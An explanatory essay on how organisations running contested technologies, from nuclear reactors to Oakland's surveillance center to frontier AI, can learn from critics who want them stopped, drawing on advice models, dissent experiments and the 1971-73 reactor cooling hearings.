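# How deployers can use input from critics who want the technology stopped

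## Who the outright opponents are and how their input reaches a program

Organisations that run contested technologies often end up using ideas from people who want those technologies stopped. This has happened in nuclear power, police surveillance, capital punishment and, more recently, the development of the most capable AI systems. In July 2013, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, activists in Oakland, California, formed a group to stop the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub that the city wanted to connect to cameras and microphones across Oakland. By September 2014, San Francisco Public Press reported, one of the group's members, Brian Hofer, was chairing the committee that wrote the center's privacy policy.

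An organisation in the city's position needs to know what it can learn from people in Hofer's, and whether advice is worth having from someone who will reject every version of the program. The critic worries that good advice may make the program harder to stop, and the same advice can both help the organisation and have that effect.

### Opponents, reformers, watchdogs and testers

A deployer is an organisation that builds, runs or authorises a technology, such as a utility, a police department, a city or an AI company. This includes bodies that never operate the equipment, such as a city council whose vote decides whether a surveillance center opens. Licensing agencies fit the definition awkwardly. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed American reactors until 1975, but private utilities built and ran them, and the agency and the utilities did not always want the same thing from a critic.

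A safeguard is a rule, limit, test or oversight body meant to reduce the harm a program does while it runs, such as a temperature limit inside a reactor. Closing the reactor for good is not a safeguard, because nothing is left running.

An outright opponent is a critic who publicly asks for a program to be stopped, banned or paused rather than run better, whatever their motives. Such a critic may oppose one program without opposing the whole field. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for a six-month pause on training AI models larger than GPT-4. It added in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that this did not imply a ban on AI research in general.

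Three other kinds of outsider are easy to confuse with the outright opponent. A reformer accepts that the program will continue and wants better rules for it. An independent safety watchdog checks the program against a standard and takes no position on whether it should exist. A hired tester looks for faults under contract, within limits the deployer sets, and the deployer decides what to do with the findings. One way to tell outsiders apart is by what would satisfy them. A new safeguard may satisfy a reformer, and a clean inspection may satisfy a watchdog. An outright opponent will accept the safeguard but keep asking for the program to end, so a deployer is mistaken if it expects a safeguard to end the opposition.

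Real organisations move between these roles. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) began in 1969 as a faculty committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ford and Kendall (1974) recount in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* that in 1972 it served as the technical arm of sixty citizens' groups in a federal hearing on reactor cooling, work a reformer could have done. In 1975 it drafted a declaration, signed by more than 2,000 scientists and engineers, that asked for a "drastic reduction" in nuclear plant construction and a halt to reactor exports. The headline of Witkin's article in Harvard's student newspaper, *Three Harvard Scientists Lead Call to Stop Nuclear Reactors*, went further than the declaration. By 1979 the group's deputy director, Carla Johnston, was telling students that the risks called for both tighter regulation, a reformer's demand, and "eventual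 shut-down", an opponent's demand (The Harvard Crimson, 1979).

The Union of Concerned Scientists has since described itself differently. On its *Nuclear Power* page, written after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, it answered "neither" to the question of whether it was for or against nuclear power. It also said it had been a watchdog for 40 years, a period that includes the 1975 declaration and Johnston's speech. In 2018 its president, Ken Kimmell, citing the climate, asked for an open mind about keeping existing reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Union of Concerned Scientists calls for policy to preserve nuclear*.

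While UCS changed roles over decades, FLI holds several at once. In October 2025 it launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and strong public support for it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) includes the text and comments from supporters, who disagreed about whether it was a ban. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The definition of an outright opponent covers pauses as well as bans, so FLI qualifies with respect to this one program whichever description is more accurate.

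The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also acts as a reformer. In February 2026 it announced a campaign of up to $8 million for state and federal AI safety rules (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). In The National's coverage (2026), the organisers described their vision as "pro-human" and denied being against technology. FLI also publishes grades for AI companies' safety practices twice a year, for which Kulp (2025) called it an "AI safety watchdog". Russell sits on the panel that awards the grades.

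Even a deployer can be on both sides. The chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, signed the call for a prohibition, as Cumming (2025) noted in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* when announcing Z.ai's poor marks. The labels work best as descriptions of what someone is asking of a particular program at a particular time, because they soon become inaccurate as permanent descriptions of an organisation.

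### How the input arrives

Opponents' input reaches programs mainly through seven channels: protest, public scorecards, lawsuits and settlements, licensing hearings, funded counter-expertise, advisory boards, and rule-writing committees. The deployer has a great deal of say over whether a rule-writing committee exists but almost none over whether a protest happens.

Opponents can protest without anyone's permission. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on 20 October 2026 to demand a pause in AI development while the public and Congress set limits. The rally was part of a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. A rally like this makes the protesters' demand very clear to the company but gives it little technical detail.

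Deployers do not choose whether to appear on a public scorecard either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies with the declared aim of "creating reputational pressure". A company can choose whether to fill in the accompanying survey.

A deployer that is sued can often choose whether to settle, and the outcome may be a rule that lasts for years. After the Oakland police broke up a demonstration at the city's port in 2003, the lawsuit that followed led to a crowd-control policy under court monitoring, EFF noted. Critics who have already taken part in official discussions can still sue. Hofer, by then the former chair of the city's privacy commission, sued Oakland in November 2025 over its police department's conduct, according to Oakland North (2025).

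A licensing hearing comes with the licence application, so the applicant cannot decline it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing from the AEC, defines its contested hearing as the process for resolving challenges to an application from "interested persons", and calls the process integral to its decisions. The government can still change the terms. On 30 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will now start soon after the agency admits a contested issue, rather than after its staff finish the technical review. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said the rule preserves public participation, but critics will probably have to build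 more of their case before they can read the staff's finished analysis. Anti-nuclear groups were already unhappy about a separate change to the hearings that the NRC must hold even when nobody objects. Three Mile Island Alert complains in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* that these hearings now take place before the safety review exists.

Funded counter-expertise means paying specialists to check the deployer's technical case on the critics' behalf. UCS did this kind of checking for the sixty citizens' groups in 1972. The deployer has chosen this channel if it voluntarily provides the money, but not if the money comes from a foundation, the critics' own supporters or a legal requirement.

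Deployers decide whether to set up an advisory board, who sits on it and whether to follow its recommendations. In 1998 British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), the company that reprocessed spent reactor fuel at Sellafield, responded to bad press by inviting its critics to a meeting at a country retreat, and dozens of meetings followed. Lowry (2003), who took part, thought the dialogue exposed BNFL to views it would not otherwise have heard. His example was a working group that recommended converting the company's plutonium into a stable form for storage, although BNFL preferred to recycle it as fuel. Greenpeace and several other environmental groups dropped out to concentrate on campaigning.

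A rule-writing committee gives opponents more influence, since its members draft text that the deployer then adopts. Here too the deployer chooses, though sometimes under heavy pressure, as Oakland's council was when it set up its privacy committee in March 2014. Tracy Rosenberg, who ran a local group called Media Alliance, was "more than a little surprised" to be asked to help, given her organisation's "not very subtle anti-surveillance position" (Rosenberg 2014). She sent in five pages of comments.

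Several of these channels depend on documents that the deployer never meant to share. Hofer told EFF that the Oakland story broke open because public records requests had produced thousands of internal papers, and none of them discussed fighting crime, the city's advertised purpose. Johnston based her 1979 talk partly on a government file of nuclear accidents released under the Freedom of Information Act.

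The critics a deployer hears from also depend on who initiates contact. The editors who reprinted Lowry's article for anti-nuclear campaigners added that most groups like theirs refuse to help find a "solution" for nuclear waste as long as plants keep producing it. A deployer that listens only to people who accept its invitations will therefore hear mostly from the more flexible opponents. The others will reach it through lawsuits, hearings or protests.

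### What can follow, and who caused it

Apart from having no effect, opponents' input can have three results relevant here, none of which is what they set out to get. The program may become safer, doing less harm while it runs. The critic may be neutralised, and either stop pressing for the program to end or lose the means to do so. The program may also become more accepted by the public or the courts, because it now has safeguards or because known critics helped to write them.

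A critic's input can change the program's operation, the critic's position and everyone else's opinion at the same time. One privacy rule can keep police out of a database, take up a campaigner's evenings for a year and reassure a council member who was about to vote no. According to its title, the Oakland City Council's (2015) resolution affirmed the right to privacy, established rules for the center's data, and authorised the center to start operating. The vote put the critics' limits into city policy, but it also gave the center the permission that the critics had organised to prevent. EFF knew the risk when it joined the committee, and explained that it took part to get as strong a policy as possible, even though many residents opposed switching on any version of the center.

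Deployers and outright opponents also tend to use different baselines when they judge whether a safeguard makes a program safer. A deployer compares the program with the safeguard to the same program without it, so almost any working safeguard is an improvement. An outright opponent compares it to having no program. If the safeguard helps keep open a program that would otherwise have closed, total harm may rise even though each year of operation causes less. Both comparisons are valid, but which one applies depends on how likely the program was to end, and the two sides usually disagree about that too.

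All of this assumes that the critic caused the safeguard, which is often the hardest thing to establish. A rule that follows a protest may have been on its way already, or an accident, a scandal, a budget cut or a court may have produced it. The people involved are poor witnesses. Johnston told her audience in 1979 that UCS's efforts had led to higher reactor safety standards and to the creation of the NRC. Those efforts may have contributed, but a group with 85,000 sponsors has reason to take the credit. Deployers have reasons to deny that pressure influenced them, or to exaggerate the critics' role when they want to look open.

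At least two other causes could explain the outcome in Oakland. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American government surveillance came out in June 2013, a month before the activists formed their group. San Francisco Public Press judged that the council's vote would probably have gone unnoticed if it had taken place a month before the disclosures. Then in early 2015 the port's commissioners, apparently without consulting the council, declined to pay for round-the-clock monitoring. That left the center without staff unless the city paid for them, a limit that did not come from the privacy committee's drafting.

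Critics' influence is sometimes easier to trace in a safeguard's wording than in its existence. The draft that Rosenberg criticised in March 2014 listed emergencies during which outside agencies could use the center, with "riot" between "epidemic" and "drought". The 2015 resolution has nearly the same list without "riot". EFF had fought to remove the word from another part of the draft, the list of permitted uses, because under California law a riot can be as few as two people disturbing the peace together. Snowden and the port's budget don't explain such a specific deletion, so the committee's critics probably caused it. It is harder to say how much the deletion protected anyone, because the port had by then decided not to pay for people to watch the screens.

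## What a critic who always says no can tell a deployer

The objection to the word "riot" was useful to Oakland whether or not the people who raised it wanted the surveillance center closed, because anyone could look up the California law and see how small a disturbance it counted as a riot. A resident who opposed every version of the center gave the committee much less to work with, because her answer would have been the same for a good draft as for a bad one.

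A critic's verdict is her overall judgment of a program, which for an outright opponent is "stop". An objection is one specific reason that someone can check by itself. "This reactor should never run" is a verdict, while "The backup pump takes four minutes to start, and the safety analysis allows two" is an objection. An engineer can settle that objection by timing the pump, whatever the critic's motives.

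A critic's motives affect which objections she raises. An opponent will look for faults that a supporter doesn't want to find, and will probably look for longer. She will also tend to leave out whatever counts in the program's favour. The deployer has to decide how much to believe her claims before checking them, and what to conclude if she reports no faults.

### A worked example

Suppose a deployer puts the chance of a serious defect in its program at 10%, and then a critic sends it a message. The deployer can revise its estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It multiplies the 10% by the chance that the critic would send this message if the defect existed, and the remaining 90% by the chance that she would send it if there were no defect. The revised probability is the first product divided by the sum of the two.

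A critic who says "stop" whatever the facts is certain to say it in either case, so the products are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Dividing 0.1 by their sum gives 10%, the same as the deployer's original estimate.

Now suppose the critic has full access to the design files, test results and staff, and the deployer counts only her documented reports of a serious defect. Assume she files one with probability 0.6 if the defect exists, since even a determined reader misses things, and 0.05 if it doesn't, since she sometimes misreads a drawing. If the chance of a defect was 10% beforehand, a report raises it to (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 57%. If she files no report, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 4.5%.

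A critic who has to work from news stories and public filings might find the same defect with probability 0.1. If she raises false alarms as often as before, her report raises the chance of a defect from 10% to 0.01 ÷ 0.055, or about 18%. If she reports nothing, the chance falls only to 0.09 ÷ 0.945, or about 9.5%. The table below shows the same results as counts for a thousand programs, a hundred of which have the defect.

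| Critic | Message | Programs with the defect | Programs without it | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access | Report | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| With access | Silence | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Without access | Report | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Without access | Silence | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |

No deployer knows these probabilities for a real critic, but the comparison depends mostly on their ratios. A defect makes a report twelve times as likely from the critic with access, but only twice as likely from the critic without it. Access also raises the number of defects reported from 10 in a hundred to 60. The deployer then has 105 reports to investigate rather than 55, but nearly all the extra ones are worth the work, because the number of false alarms stays at 45.

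Giving critics access to a deployer's files makes their reports more useful, and it affects the value of their silence even more. A deployer that keeps its files closed and then points out that critics have found nothing is relying on evidence that lowered the estimated chance of a defect by half a percentage point. If a critic has read everything and still has nothing serious to report, that chance falls by more than half.

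A critic who wants a program closed has reason to be wary of inspecting it. She gains little if she finds nothing wrong, and the deployer may advertise the result. She may prefer to decline so that she doesn't seem to have approved the equipment. That can be a sensible choice for her, but it leaves the deployer and the people living near the program with weaker evidence.

### Why an opponent's yes counts for more than her no

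The critic in the example doesn't choose what to say and simply has some chance of finding something, but political scientists and economists have also modelled advisers who choose their words to get what they want. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert worked out how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. He found that in some reasonable circumstances she should favour advisers who already share her leaning, a habit he called selective exposure or "bolstering". This held even when the biased advice was no easier to get and she did not value it for its own sake.

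There is a reason for this beyond deployers' preference for listening to their friends. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) makes it easier to follow with a model, based on Calvert's, of a policy maker deciding on a project. The algebra works with any numbers. In a simple example, the project's unknown merit is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and +10. A deployer that leans in favour adds 4 to the merit and goes ahead if it expects the total to be above zero. An adviser sees the true merit, adds his own leaning, and recommends "go ahead" if his total is above zero and "stop" if it is below.

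An adviser who shares the deployer's leaning of 4 says "stop" only when the merit is below −4. The merit in those cases averages −7, so the deployer adds its leaning of 4, expects a total of −3, and drops the project. An opponent with a leaning of −5 says "stop" whenever the merit is below 5, which happens three-quarters of the time. The merit in those cases averages −2.5, so the deployer expects a total of +1.5 and carries on. With these numbers, the deployer will ignore a "stop" from anyone whose leaning is below −2. An opponent whose leaning is below −10 always says "stop", whatever the merit.

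An opponent's "go ahead" would be much better news than a supporter's. The opponent at −5 gives it only when the merit is above 5, so the average merit after it is 7.5, compared with just 3 after a supporter's approval. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the same logic to warnings in foreign policy. She argued that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of harm in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

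The deployer in the example was going ahead anyway, so an opponent's approval would be good news but wouldn't change its decision. That approval is more useful to someone who is undecided or leaning against, such as a city council. Suppose a council has a leaning of −4. If the deployer's like-minded adviser recommends the project, the council expects 3 − 4 = −1 and rejects it. If the opponent recommends it, the council expects 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 and approves. Letterie and Swank showed that a policy maker who must win a vote has a reason to choose an adviser closer to the doubters, even though she learns less from him. A deployer may therefore invite a critic more to persuade the council than to find faults.

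Voters seem to give surprising approvals more weight. Using data on voting intentions and newspaper reading before the 2000 and 2004 elections, *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that newspaper endorsements influenced American readers, but that an endorsement of a Democrat had less influence from a left-leaning paper than from a neutral or right-leaning one. Endorsements of Republicans likewise had less influence from right-leaning papers. According to Brown University (2011), the *New York Times*'s endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 and the *Dallas Morning News*'s endorsement of George W. Bush each won over less than 1% of the paper's readers. The largest effects came from the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Denver Post*, whose choices were more surprising. The study did not test whether readers were right to be persuaded.

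Outright opponents seldom approve of a whole program, and their approval is easy to misread when they do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' 2018 request for an open mind about existing reactors deserved more attention than the same request from a utility. But the request was based on the climate, so it was evidence that closing reactors had become more harmful and gave a reactor operator little information about its pumps. It is more common, and more useful, for an opponent to drop one objection while still opposing the program, for example by accepting after a test that the pump starts in time.

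### Advice that nobody can check

Opponents usually say how bad the danger is as well as whether to stop. Discounting their estimate for exaggeration does not recover everything they know, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed why in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, an adviser privately knows a number and can send any message about it without effort or penalty. Nobody can verify the message, and each side knows what the other wants.

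Suppose a critic knows how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the deployer knows only that every value is equally likely. The deployer wants its restrictions to match the danger exactly, and the critic wants them 0.1 stricter. If the deployer believed her exact figures, she would add 0.1 to each, and if it then subtracted 0.1, she would add more. She can't credibly report an exact figure, but with these numbers she can credibly report whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The deployer then sets restrictions at 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the critic wants restrictions of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 she prefers 0.15 and above it she prefers 0.65, so she has no reason to lie.

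The critic's report gets less precise as her aims and the deployer's move apart. With a gap of 0.05 she can credibly use three categories, and with a gap of 0.25 or more she can convey nothing. The gap is larger still for a critic who wants the maximum restriction regardless of the danger, so in the model her verdict tells the deployer nothing. In 2021 Kono and Kandori, in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that such categories exist and supplied a corrected one, so the theorem still holds.

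Deployers could easily misapply this model. It covers advice that nobody can check, such as a critic's feeling that the company's culture is reckless, but it doesn't cover the pump.

### Advice that the deployer can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on advice into two groups. In the first, which includes Sobel and Crawford's work, the adviser can say anything. In the second, she can withhold information but cannot lie, because the decision maker can verify whatever she presents. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied the second case in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* to see when a decision maker can rely on people who have a stake in the outcome.

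"Relying on the Information of Interested Parties", a 1986 paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, found that one interested party may be enough to bring out the relevant facts, provided the decision maker knows which facts matter, knows what the party wants and reasons carefully about what she has left out. If an opponent runs ten tests on a reactor's cooling system and shows the deployer three failures, a careful deployer that knows there were ten tests will conclude that the other seven went well, because she would have shown it any other failures. This works only if the deployer knows how many tests she ran. Otherwise, the three failures could have come from three tests or three hundred.

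A less careful decision maker cannot generally make up the difference by hearing from several interested parties. The exception is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the decision maker then needs less prior knowledge and sophistication. A company's engineers will present the evidence for the program and an outright opponent will present the evidence against it, so a licensing board that hears both may see nearly everything. This is a reason to hear from opponents in particular, since a reformer who shares many of the company's aims may have less reason to bring out the worst results. But both sides need the same evidence. If the engineers have the test files and the opponent has only newspaper cuttings, the board may not hear about failures recorded in the files.

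### How real opponents depart from the models

Real opponents can exaggerate evidence without inventing it. A press release can describe a real but small leak as a near-disaster. In the worked example, suppose a critic with full access reports a serious defect in 30% of the programs that have none, rather than 5%. Her report now raises the chance of a defect only to about 18%, the same as a report from the critic with no access. Her silence still lowers it to about 6%. Exaggeration therefore makes her reports less informative to a greater degree than her silence, so it is still worth noticing when a critic who often raises alarms stops.

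Checking the details limits the damage, and a deployer that replies to each objection in writing also builds a record of how often each critic was right. The deployer has to judge that record fairly. An engineer who dislikes the critic's verdict may mark an objection as false because its headline was exaggerated, even though the leak it reported was real.

An outright opponent may also withhold what she finds, for a reason that a reformer doesn't have. If she reports a fault that the deployer can fix cheaply, the deployer will fix it and she will have one less reason for closing the program. She may instead save the fault for a lawsuit, or concentrate on problems that nobody can fix. Suppose the critic with access files only half of the defects she would otherwise have reported. If she reports nothing, the chance of a defect is then about 7.6% rather than 4.5%. Many opponents would report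 a dangerous fault anyway, since the people at risk are the people they are trying to protect. But a deployer should be less reassured by silence from a critic who is preparing a case against it.

In Letterie and Swank's model, all advisers are equally competent and see the project's true merit. In practice, opponents often know less than the deployer's own staff about how the equipment works but more about something else, such as privacy law or what an evacuation would do to their town. The activists who knew why "riot" was a dangerous word, for example, may have known nothing about the center's servers. A deployer therefore has to judge competence separately for each objection.

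*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the loyal adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias keeps growing, the leader eventually drops the informed adviser instead. This suggests that a deployer who adds a friendly reviewer to balance a hostile one could make the hostile one less candid. The result is theoretical and assumes that advisers act rationally, and real campaigners may have quite different reasons for being candid.

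### Sincere critics and assigned ones

A deployer that finds real opponents exhausting could ask an employee to argue their case as a devil's advocate. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long doubted that this works. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she described two experiments that compared role-players with people who seemed to mean what they said.

The first, which began in 1998, put participants in groups of four, separated by partitions and communicating by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone began with a figure below $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the other three were pre-programmed. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third also agreed in one condition, but in the other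 two used identical arguments for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases, and recorded whether they favoured the participant's own side or considered both. People who had faced the sincere dissenter wrote the most original thoughts and considered both sides evenly. People who had faced the devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting the position they already held, so the exercise seems to have reassured them.

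One possible explanation was that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by having groups of four discuss a management problem over eight rounds. One member was an accomplice of the researchers who typed the same scripted comments every time. In one condition she appeared to be a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of her arguments, or known to match them. The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality.

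The sincere dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones than any of the devil's advocates. The three devil's advocate conditions did not differ significantly on either measure. In the last of these, the accomplice argued for something the group knew she believed, using exactly the sincere dissenter's words, but the benefit disappeared because the experimenter had asked her to play the role. If this carries over to companies and councils, inviting a known opponent to serve as the official critic could reduce her effect on listeners, even if she says exactly the same things.

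The "sincere" dissenters followed the same script as the role-players, so the experiments measured the effect of believing that a critic was sincere. They could not show whether real opponents raise better objections than role-players. Real opponents may well do so, since they have spent years on the subject.

Nemeth's example from outside the laboratory is the Vatican. The Church abolished the traditional devil's advocate in 1983. When it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church listened and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his testimony led to closer scrutiny of the evidence, but she doesn't point to any step of the inquiry that it changed.

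Later research supports part of this. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. The researchers divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same weaker candidate did badly, and groups whose members initially disagreed made better decisions. The disagreements were genuine, unlike those in the scripted studies, but the experiment did not compare genuine disagreement with role-play.

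Other work suggests that assigned critics can be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and created dissent in two formal ways, through a devil's advocate and through dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to propose an alternative plan. The devil's advocate groups took longer but based their plans on better assumptions. Since no group had a sincere dissenter, the result doesn't contradict Nemeth's, but it does suggest that an organisation with no real opponent can still benefit from choosing its method carefully. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Reid Hastie favour a stronger version called red teaming, in which teams compete to defeat each other's plans. Nemeth objects that the competitors are still acting.

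O'Connor and Nemeth's research review, *Better Than Individuals?* (2019), again concluded that dissent should be authentic and that role-played dissent is less effective. Because Nemeth co-wrote it, the review restates the earlier conclusion more than it independently tests it.

Laboratory groups also differ greatly from a utility or a police department. The participants in Nemeth's experiments had no budget or career at stake. They could not see or hear the dissenter, who had no history with them and could not sue them or talk to a newspaper. In an organisation, staff may have argued with the same opponent for ten years and stopped reading her letters. The experiments measured only thoughts and suggested solutions, whereas a new idea in an organisation has to get past managers, lawyers and a budget before it changes the equipment.

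It is also unclear which of the laboratory conditions an outright opponent resembles. Nemeth gives two reasons why role-play fails. Role-players do not show the courage of someone who holds an unpopular belief, and their listeners know that they cannot persuade an actor to drop a role. An outright opponent has that courage. But if the staff are sure that nothing will change her mind, they may treat her much as the participants treated the devil's advocate, and use the meeting to rehearse their own arguments. A deployer can partly avoid this by putting one objection on the agenda at a time, because an opponent who will never accept the reactor can still change her mind about the pump.

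## Whether opponents' scrutiny makes a system safer: reactor cooling rules, 1971 to 1973

In 1971 opponents of nuclear power argued that the emergency cooling in American reactors might not work. This was much harder to check than a pump's start time, because nobody would break a pipe in a full-size plant as a test. The AEC, which promoted nuclear power as well as licensing it, had just issued rules on emergency cooling without a hearing. It then held one, listened to its critics for months, and tightened the rules, though it is less clear that the critics caused the change.

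### The accident and the system meant to control it

Most American reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel. The fuel is uranium oxide, in pellets stacked inside long, thin tubes called cladding. The tubes are made of zircaloy, which is mostly zirconium. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the radioactive material left in the fuel keeps giving off heat, so the core needs water even when the reactor is off.

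In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. In the worst case the AEC required designers to consider, the largest pipe breaks in two and water pours from both ends. The pressure drops, much of the remaining water flashes to steam, and the cladding heats up.

Hot zirconium reacts with steam to form a layer of oxide, releasing hydrogen and heat, which speeds the reaction up. Some of the oxygen also soaks into the metal underneath and makes it brittle. Brittle tubes may hold together while they are hot and then shatter when cold water reaches them. If enough shatter, the core can collapse into a heap that water cannot flow through. Gas inside the tubes can also make them swell and narrow the channels between the rods.

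The emergency core cooling system is a set of tanks, pumps, valves and pipes that refills the reactor before the core melts. The AEC relied on it more as reactors got larger. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history by the NRC's own historian, the AEC had realised by 1966 that the containment building might not hold in the radioactivity from a melted core. The emergency cooling therefore had to keep the core from melting.

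### Rules written in a hurry

The first serious doubts came from the AEC's own contractors. In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break. The model was a poor copy of a power plant, with a core nine inches long instead of 144 and one cooling loop instead of two to four. But nobody had predicted the result, which also cast doubt on the computer programs engineers used to predict accidents.

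Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had meanwhile been testing cladding, which manufacturers maintained would not fail below 2,700°F. The researchers found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, and after thirty-five minutes at only 1,950°F.

The AEC tried to keep both sets of results to itself and at first did not tell even its congressional oversight committee. On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* put the Idaho tests on its front page. On 19 June the AEC announced interim criteria for emergency cooling, which took effect on publication ten days later. Walker concludes that the hurry was mainly political. Congressional hearings were to open on 22 June, more than fifty plant applications were under review, and the licensing boards needed something to base their rulings on. The AEC's internal task force had not finished its work, and some of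 its members thought the computer programs were unreliable on key points.

Under the criteria, calculations for each plant had to show that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F in an accident and that no more than 1% of it would react with water or steam. The core also had to keep a shape that water could cool, and the cooling had to last. Some plants could meet the criteria only by running at lower power (derating). The expected cuts ranged from about 2% at Indian Point II in New York to 7 or 8% at two Turkey Point reactors in Florida.

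Opponents affected the timing, though they did not write any of this. Intervenors (outside parties allowed to present evidence and question witnesses at a licensing or rule-making hearing) were already citing doubts about emergency cooling in individual licence cases. The AEC's staff knew the Idaho results would make those arguments more convincing.

### From many licence cases to one hearing

In July 1971 UCS, which was contesting the licence for the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, published a report concluding that emergency cooling was "likely to fail". It asked for a moratorium on new operating licences until the question was settled. Three months later it criticized the interim criteria, saying that the 2,300°F limit was too high, the computer codes were "highly inadequate", and the wording on the core's shape was too vague to mean anything.

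Walker found no new technical information in the first report. He credits UCS with putting the problem in terms journalists could follow. But the second report's criticisms were close to what the AEC was hearing in private. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, told the agency that his staff doubted a 2,300°F limit would prevent embrittlement under all conditions.

By the autumn, intervenors were challenging the same criteria in one licence case after another. In late November the AEC announced a single hearing to decide whether to keep them. Industry and environmentalists had both wanted this, according to a footnote in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. But the intervenors disliked the planned format, a "legislative-type" hearing in which people make statements to a panel and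 nobody has a right to question them.

The intervenors' lawyers met the AEC's director of regulation, Manning Muntzing, on 29 November, the day they learned of the plan. In a letter to Muntzing on behalf of himself and eight others, the Chicago lawyer Myron Cherry set out the intervenors' offer (Cherry, 1971). They would stop challenging the criteria in separate licence cases, pool their requests for documents, and form a committee to avoid all questioning the same witness. In return they wanted sworn witnesses, cross-examination, access to the AEC's documents, power to summon experts, and a decision based on the transcript. Cherry added that his clients were seriously considering suing to stop the proceeding if they did not get a fair hearing. He called such a suit a wasted effort, though perhaps a necessary one.

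In January 1972 the AEC granted much of what the intervenors' lawyers had asked for. Participants could question one another's witnesses and request relevant documents, and the Commission would base its decision on the hearing record. It did not grant subpoena power, replace the presiding officer as the lawyers had wanted, or suspend the licence cases in the meantime. The AEC's staff later described the arrangement as an experiment the Commission had chosen at its own discretion. That is legally true, but the Commission had announced a different kind of hearing six weeks earlier and changed it after the lawyers' meeting and letter. Of everything the intervenors might take credit for, this change is the easiest to trace to them.

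### What the questioning brought out

The sixty or so groups and individuals that UCS was advising joined forces as the Consolidated National Intervenors. They faced the AEC's staff, four reactor manufacturers and a group of utilities. The safety hearings opened on 27 January 1972. The hearings took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the Federal Register (1974), the government's official journal of regulations.

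The intervenors spent over fifty of the first 122 hearing days questioning other parties' witnesses, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). The staff estimated that participants had received far more than 50,000 pages of documents. These included internal memoranda that the agency could have withheld, drafts of drafts, consultants' comments, and over a hundred pages of secretaries' notes of conversations between the staff and its consultants.

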